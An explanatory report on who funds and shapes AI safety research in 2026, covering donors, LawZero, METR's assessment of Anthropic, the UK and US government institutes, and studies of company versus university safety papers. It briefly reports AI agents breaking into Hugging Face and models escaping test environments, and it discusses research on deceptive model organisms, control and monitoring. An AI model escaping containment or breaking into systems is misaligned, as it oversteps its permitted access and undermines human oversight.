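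The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and they can go to any cause. But if AI safety received 1% of the $38 billion in one year, that would be $380 million, well over twice what Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025. Most of the wealth is still in shares. In November 2026, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. A researcher who leaves a job now because of this money is taking a similar but smaller risk than people took with FTX. Anthropic has a product and revenue, but a fall in its share price would cut the income of every group that relies on these donors at the same time.

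The money could also affect which work gets done. Many of the donors joined Anthropic because they believe a careful company should help build frontier AI and technical research can make it safe. They will probably like proposals that fit those beliefs. A group campaigning to stop the training of more powerful models would be asking them to fund work that could lower the value of their own shares. Some might well fund it anyway, since some people at the companies have called for slower development. But a group that needs their money has a reason not to propose such a campaign.

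These donations could also help safety groups, because hundreds of new donors could disagree with one another and with Coefficient, and individuals can give to lobbying groups that a foundation can't support. The benefit depends largely on whether the donors make their own decisions or all turn to the few existing advisers. The older funders also have some ties to Anthropic, since Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part.

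### State money for LawZero

LawZero has sought government funding instead. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, founded the Montreal nonprofit in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* put its early private funding at just over US$35 million. In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the government had signed a letter of intent and that LawZero, which then had about 30 staff, hoped to grow to more than 200 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

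In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio put the commitment at more than $200 million, presumably in US dollars, about six times LawZero's earlier private funding. He also wrote that LawZero had a plan to raise billions more and answered to no shareholders.

LawZero now has to satisfy the governments of Canada and Germany, which want more from it than research. It will open an office in Berlin and build its computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, praised the investment for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit so that market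 and government pressures would not compromise its work.

LawZero had planned Scientist AI before this money arrived, and there is no public sign that either government has interfered with the science. Pressure is more likely to come later. A minister who has paid for a national AI capability will want to show voters a working system, and a paper explaining why Scientist AI can't work would be hard to present as a success. Growth also makes it harder to change course, because 30 researchers can drop an idea after a bad year more easily than 200 people with two offices and a data centre. But no ordinary safety nonprofit could afford to try the idea at this scale.

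### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Donors and governments can pay an evaluator's staff, but only a company can give those staff access to its unreleased models and internal records. METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows that an evaluator can learn a lot with a company's help, but that the company can keep much of it from everyone else.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on staff numbers, training compute, Anthropic's internal use of AI, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026),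 METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, but it got more access overall than it had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

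| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic is now improving twice as fast as before, it would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a person who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait a week for the results. Lorica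 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

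As when it reviews its own papers, a company can make the same redaction to avoid speeding up rivals or to protect trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. METR had negotiated a partial remedy that let it disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know where they are taking METR's word.

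The public still learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't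 establish whether METR's work influenced that decision.

### Can METR afford to criticise Anthropic?

In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff employee-like access, with company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the idea to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR isn't independent enough, has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

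The last objection is right as things stand. Anthropic can decline METR's requests or end its access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned, as part of the assessment, to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this allocation as one of three measures that outside evaluators should monitor. Anthropic also published its own snapshot of the figures. A completed check would have helped outsiders judge such a snapshot, and would have interested safety researchers who want to know what share of the chips they could expect.

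Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant whose partner worked at the audited company would normally have to withdraw. In the Anthropic assessment, METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company and received an offer, then declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but few people have the skills for this work, and the companies want to hire many of them.

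METR's record is the best evidence that it can be critical. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the longer assessment, so METR evidently didn't lose access over the criticism. One case is reassuring, though METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. A finding that forced a company to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

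Access also steers what evaluators study. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) divides its work into capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, and says that each part will feed directly into how companies manage risk and governments track it. This makes sense for a group that wants companies to act on its findings, but an evaluator would find it harder to take up a question that no company wanted to help with, such as whether one had misled its customers. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see their written reasoning. The companies approved which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. A company that declined to take part would not have appeared in the results.

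### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models, and used them mostly for data analysis. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens. Free tokens matter less than a fee would, because they can't be used to pay salaries, but a group that had to buy them would have less money for staff. Refusing fees makes METR more dependent on donors. If donations from Anthropic staff became a large part of its budget, it would be hard to call METR financially independent, even if it took no money from the company itself.

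Irregular, a security company, sells tests to AI developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. It can grow without foundation grants, but its customers are the companies it tests, and they can buy from someone else. OpenAI offers outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Under that policy, assessors can't earn more from a contract by reporting a favorable result, but they still want to be hired again.

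The consulting firm Accenture also evaluates Anthropic's models. It is so large that losing this work would hardly affect it, so it is less dependent than a small nonprofit. But in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude and help clients adopt it. A harsh report on Claude could therefore damage a service Accenture sells. Of the three evaluators, METR would benefit least from a favourable report, but it would also suffer most if a company stopped cooperating.

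Even with better rules on money, evaluators would lack the kind of agreed standards that accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Evaluators therefore have to use their judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to find where that judgement is wrong. METR's team didn't fully agree about Anthropic's speed, and outsiders can't work out who was right from the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

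## What does government work allow and rule out?

A government could pass a law requiring companies to show it their models, which a nonprofit such as METR can't do. But Britain's AISI and America's CAISI still need companies' agreement to test most unreleased models. Their researchers can read secret intelligence and advise ministers directly, but they work for politicians who can change an institute's subject, department or name at short notice.

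### How the two institutes compare

AISI belonged to Britain's science and technology department until July 2026. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

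Neither institute seems to have been established by legislation. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described AISI as a directorate of its old department, and NIST credits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with re-establishing the American body in June 2025. If neither was, politicians can reorganise either one without a vote in the legislature.

The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, its job adverts and the national spending plans. In those plans, the UK government set aside £240 million for the institute over several years. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's duties but not its budget, headcount or pay.

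| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of the Cabinet Office | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £66 million a year | No figure on NIST's page |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No figure on NIST's page; "tiny", according to ABC News |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers | No figure on NIST's page |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies, and since June 2026 under a federal framework |
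| What it publishes | Papers, blog posts and testing software; it shares other results privately | Guidelines, research posts and assessments of Chinese models |

At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, so its researchers can run far larger experiments than a university group with four chips can.

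### Research that ministers can use

On its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute offers researchers "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". It also asks for people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't", so its researchers are still expected to produce work that is useful to decision-makers.

Suppose a minister must decide in March whether to ask companies for stronger safeguards against biological weapons. A study of how much today's models help a novice make such weapons is much more useful before that decision than after it. A theory of why models deceive people might matter more in the end, but no current decision depends on it, so a researcher who wants to work on it has to persuade the institute's leaders that it will bear on a later one.

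The US government's priorities are further from traditional safety research. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, making other countries more receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Someone who studies whether models hide their aims could probably fit that work under secure deployment, but would have to argue that it belongs there.

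### Secret information

Governments classify information when its release could harm national security, and only people with the right clearance may see it. Access to such information helps with some safety questions. For example, a tester judging whether a chatbot gives useful advice on making a pathogen has to know which methods work, and much of that knowledge is rightly kept secret.

A test that relies on secret knowledge is hard to publish. If AISI reported that a model had answered 70% of its classified questions correctly, other researchers couldn't check whether the questions were good. The people who wrote them would also have little to show a university hiring committee. A company's publication review can also keep a paper secret, but employees can ask the company to reverse the decision, whereas disclosing classified material may be a crime.

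Clearance also limits who can do the work. AISI hires people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs, and not every job needs vetting. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from Brazil to London could start alignment work straight away but might wait two years to join a project that uses secret intelligence. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and coordinates with defence, energy and intelligence agencies that can do classified ones.

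### Civil-service pay and hiring

Ordinary British civil-service salaries are too low to attract many machine learning researchers, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds an allowance. Its advert for a *Cyber Security researcher* lists five levels of pay. At the lowest, a base salary of £35,720 plus the allowance comes to between £65,000 and £75,000. At the highest, the allowance makes up £76,230 of the £145,000 total. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £19,900 a year at the top level. This contribution is generous by most standards but does little to close the gap with a company that pays in equity.

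AISI does pay more at the very top. *Chief Research Officer*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for a new head of research, offered £230,000 to £240,000. Geoffrey Irving left his post as the institute's chief scientist that year. In September, Jade Leung stepped back from full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung cited personal circumstances, so these changes aren't evidence that pay drove people out.

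In the researcher advert, applicants are asked to stay for at least 24 months. In that time, a researcher can build a good set of tests and see ministers use the results, and someone on leave from a university could stay that long.

Kristen Smith (2026) reported in March that CAISI was also looking to hire AI experts as its work under the White House's AI Action Plan grew.

### Why companies let governments in

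AISI and CAISI can compare models from several companies, which a researcher inside one company can rarely do. METR has done this too, but government testers can also use classified information.

In Britain this access depends on goodwill. A minister told Parliament that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If so, AISI has a reason to keep that respect, much as METR does. A harsh finding shouldn't do AISI much harm if the company accepts it as fair, but it might if the company disputes it in public.

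Some members of Parliament doubt that voluntary commitments are enough. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether they were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA helps fund AISI's grants, so Anthropic, which AISI tests, now employs the chair of one of AISI's funders.

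CAISI's access is also formally voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing before release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* adds that these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Commerce Department directives. Political priorities can therefore affect what CAISI's staff test even when a company is willing to cooperate.

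### The June 2026 executive order

A month after those deals, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

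CAISI already tested models before release, so the order probably changed the consequences of its work more than the work itself. Before June, a worrying test result would have led mainly to a conversation with the developer. Now the department that runs CAISI has shown that it can take a model off the market, which gives companies more reason both to give CAISI access and to dispute its conclusions.

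The 30-day limit also suits some questions better than others. Testers can run a prepared set of hacking or biology tasks in that time, but they would struggle to find out why a model behaves strangely, or how it affects people who use it for months. METR needed eleven weeks to study the pace of research at one company.

It is hard to be more definite because the administration won't explain how the framework operates. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still refusing to explain it in early November. Outsiders have little way to check who decides that a model is too dangerous to release, or on what evidence. A researcher could spend a year on tests that help to delay a product and never be able to tell anyone how much the tests mattered. Keeping a model's weaknesses secret is easy to defend,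 but it is much harder to justify hiding the rules, which companies and the public need to know whatever a test finds.

### Did the 2025 renamings change the research?

Britain and the United States both removed the word "Safety" from the names of their government AI institutes in 2025. The effect on research was small in Britain and larger in the United States.

When AISI opened in November 2023, it planned to test models for dangerous capabilities, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and tied its work more closely to national security and crime (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, House of Lords, 2025). It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

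AISI kept most of its original subjects. Its current research areas include cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment, control over misaligned systems, and whether models could copy themselves or evade human oversight. Five months after the renaming, it launched a large grant programme on alignment, a traditional safety topic. When a member of Parliament asked about the safety of human-level AI in January 2026, the minister replied that AISI studies emerging risks "with serious security implications", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That description easily covers loss of control but not discrimination by hiring software, so a researcher studying such discrimination had good reason to see the new name as a real change.

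In the United States, the institute's published work changed along with its name. Under the old name, it drafted guidelines on the misuse of AI, worked with its British counterpart to test a model before release, studied how attackers can hijack AI agents, and hosted a meeting of similar bodies from other countries. Of the 16 items NIST lists from after the renaming, four concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Others deal with the statistics of AI tests, monitoring after release and federal purchasing. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a project to help industry set standards for AI agents.

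CAISI's stated remit explains much of what work there allows and rules out. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to assess foreign models, and to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. Loss of control doesn't fit well under "demonstrable risks" if it is seen as a problem with future systems.

The new remit may not be the only cause. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, and any administration would probably have wanted its models tested. Anyone can also download most of the Chinese models that CAISI assessed, so CAISI can test them and publish the results without permission, whereas an agreement with an American company may restrict what it can report. Chinese models would therefore be overrepresented in CAISI's publications even if it spent most of its time on American ones.

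Still, ABC News went too far in reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027, and advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. The advice is close to traditional safety research, and it followed a year in which several companies' models had broken out of their test environments. Perhaps loss of control is now demonstrable enough for government to work on.

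CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to improve the technology's image. This time only the name seems to have changed, because NIST's page lists the same duties Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "AI" replaced by "SI".

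### A new prime minister

AISI's move in July 2026 shows how quickly politics can affect a researcher's job, even without an election. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, a member of the same party, as prime minister and within a week had spread technology policy across several departments. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) found that experts disagreed about whether this was wise. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would cause more uncertainty and a loss of focus, just as the old science department had recovered from the disruption of being set up.

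The move could be a promotion for AISI, which is now closer to the prime minister, who has also set up an AI taskforce. But there were signs of strain that summer. In July, a parliamentary committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. It waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when its members were away. The committee's chair complained in a letter to AISI's director (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The letter gives no reason for the delay, so the reorganisation is only one possible explanation.

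The uncertainty also affected researchers outside government. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round of alignment grants from the AI Security Institute (AISI) would open that summer. By August AISI's website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, said without giving a reason that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A university group that had planned to hire a postdoctoral researcher with that money would have had to find other funding.

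### The Alignment Project

The first round was large for this field. AISI launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Coefficient's own figure for that year is larger and covers technical safety more broadly. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million.

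The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of less than 8%, compared with 19% at the National Science Foundation. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average would be about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole fund. Grantees could also get computing power and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

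AISI wanted ideas from outside machine learning. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists information theory, cryptography, cognitive science and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for any computer. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who study how rules and information affect behaviour. One of their questions is whether designers can make an AI system safer by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, researchers could predict what kind of model a training run will produce, and perhaps steer the run away from bad ones. LawZero received a grant for Scientist AI.

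Few of these projects will help ministers with near-term decisions, so the grants let AISI support slow, theoretical work that its own staff might find hard to justify. They also let professors who don't want to join the civil service work with it.

Companies that AISI tests paid for part of this fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio led the project, so a company couldn't simply choose the proposals it liked. Company money is also less worrying in a fund for mathematics than it would be in AISI's own testing budget. But if AISI came to depend on company money for later rounds, it would have another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

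### Can AISI publish bad news?

On 29 November 2026 the two directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the state of AI safety (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published the letter the following day, and AISI put it on its own website.

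So AISI can publish a conclusion that the industry dislikes, even though it needs the industry's cooperation. But this was a fairly easy case, because Burnham was calling for international action on AI that same day and the letter supported that call. The warning was also about the methods in general and didn't single out any company. It would take more courage to publish evidence that one company's new model was unsafe while that company was threatening to end AISI's access.

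A finding that embarrassed ministers would be an even harder test. Since July the Cabinet Office has been responsible both for AISI and for getting the civil service to use more AI. If AISI found that a chatbot the government had just bought could leak people's tax records, the department that had promoted the chatbot would also oversee the researchers who wanted to publish the finding.

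## Do companies and universities publish different kinds of safety research?

Yes, but the difference is smaller than critics of the companies tend to suggest. Companies concentrate more on training and testing models, while universities publish more on bias, misinformation and medicine. Neither publishes much research on the deployment stage.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers labelled 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. A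 peer-reviewed version with the same title (2026) uses the same papers.

### How the papers were counted

Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own websites, including research blog posts.

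To find safety papers, the researchers first kept those whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias", "control" or "testing". This removed about half. A language model from OpenAI then screened the remaining titles and abstracts, rejected about two-thirds of the papers, and put each of the others into one of eight categories, such as alignment, interpretability, or ethics and bias.

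Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at an institution outside the study, OpenAI would get half a paper and Stanford a quarter. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

Strauss and colleagues put safety at 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, though their printed totals give nearly 17% for companies. But a company can raise its safety share by publishing less of its other research. If 10 of a company's 100 research projects concern safety, and it publishes all 10 but only half of the other 90, safety makes up 18% of its papers. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a blog post that sorted the publications on three companies' websites, pointed out that these companies publish little of their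 work on making language models more capable. The 16% therefore probably overstates how much of the companies' research is about safety.

### The citation gap

Company papers had 78 citations on average and university papers 22. Google DeepMind had more citations than any four of the universities combined. For safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, reported a similar pattern across a wider collection of safety articles in *The state of global AI safety research*. American universities such as Carnegie Mellon were among the biggest producers of these articles, but Google had the largest number of highly cited ones.

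Citations are a rough measure of influence. Researchers who experiment on a company's model normally cite the paper that introduced the model, even if that paper didn't influence their choice of question. The data is also incomplete. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues' data seems to include only an earlier version with no citation count. Adding those citations would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters, so leaving them out makes the gap look smaller.

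### Which risks each group writes about

Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for words connected with eight areas they consider high-risk. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, so the table below also gives each count as a share of the group's papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of both groups' papers labelled as safety |
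|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |
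| All eight areas | 217 (6.1%) | 67 (4.4%) | not given |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because some papers match two areas.

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. Commercial usefulness could explain both differences. A law firm that catches a chatbot inventing court cases may stop paying for it, whereas a fake news story mostly harms people who aren't customers of the company whose model generated it.

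Medicine and finance don't fit this explanation well. Hospitals and banks are valuable customers, yet companies wrote about both areas less often than universities did. A simpler explanation is that universities have medical and business schools. The search for medical papers relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", which a professor who works with doctors would naturally use.

In most of the other areas, the counts are too small to support a conclusion. In behaviour, for example, one more company paper would put companies ahead of universities. Only the differences in medicine, misinformation and accuracy are too large to be due to a few papers.

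The overall gap is small too. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers in these areas instead of 67. Companies' interest in accuracy narrows the gap. Without that row, the shares would be roughly 5.4% for universities and 3.0% for companies. Even so, about 19 in 20 university papers fell outside all eight areas. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's own summary, opens by giving the share as 4% of "generative AI papers", which is the companies' figure and leaves out the universities' 6%.

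### How far to trust the comparison

The biggest problem is that a keyword can identify a paper's subject but not whether anybody studied a system in use. A paper about training a model to summarise hospital notes would count under medicine, even if it examined no risk and the model was never used with real patients. By Strauss and colleagues' own labels, only about 40% of the papers in the table are safety research.

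The behaviour search could also easily have missed a study of whether companion chatbots make people dependent. Its terms included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them), but not "attachment", "dependence" or "loneliness". They did include "reward hacking", which researchers mostly study during training.

Strauss and colleagues give better evidence on deployment in a footnote. They asked two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The share was roughly the same for company and university papers. The range is imprecise because the models couldn't classify many of the papers, but the result suggests that both groups neglect deployment.

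The main classification is hard to check. Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, and they do not report testing its labels against human judgement. Each paper could go into only one category, and several papers on sycophancy and persuasion were placed under alignment or elsewhere, which made research on risks after deployment look scarcer than it was.

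The collection is also uneven. Strauss and colleagues didn't gather papers from Meta's website, and 92 papers had no abstract. They counted research posts on Anthropic's site but not similar posts on professors' blogs. The study leaves out nonprofits and governments, so it can't show whether METR or AISI does the work that companies and universities neglect. It also leaves out every university outside the United States, including China's Tsinghua University. ETO's *AI safety* lists 588 safety articles from Tsinghua from 2019 to 2024, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646.

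Strauss and colleagues' view of risk affects what they count as a gap. They regard commercial activity as a major source of danger and call worries about autonomous AI "speculative". Someone most worried about losing control of AI would have picked different areas, and might have found the universities lagging.

### What the companies published up to 2024

In an earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked instead at technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 such papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

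Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about making models reliable on unusual inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one was about "model organisms", which are simple models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. None was mainly about risks from AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling a model that might have bad goals.

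Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback made chatbots both more helpful and less offensive, so companies had good reasons to pay for it. They had much less reason to pay for work on model organisms. News that a company had built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and if one of its products later deceived somebody, the experiment might help to prove in court that the company had known of the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected that, without outside support, progress would be slow on model organisms, risks from interacting AI systems, and "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system is safe.

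Their theory explains the large amount of work on human feedback better than it explains the work on interpretability. Interpretability made up almost a quarter of the papers, although companies had little commercial use for it at the time. They deliberately left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, and those values may explain some of the interpretability work.

The survey also missed papers. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the survey, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Oscar Delaney replied that the search covered only papers linked from the companies' websites and preprints with certain words in the title, and that adding others by hand would have been inconsistent. The survey's count of zero papers on interacting AI systems is misleading for similar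 reasons. Google DeepMind had published "Melting Pot", a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but the title contained none of the search terms.

Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney and colleagues' list of Anthropic and OpenAI papers. Both studies found that companies concentrate on alignment, but because their data overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Newer counts

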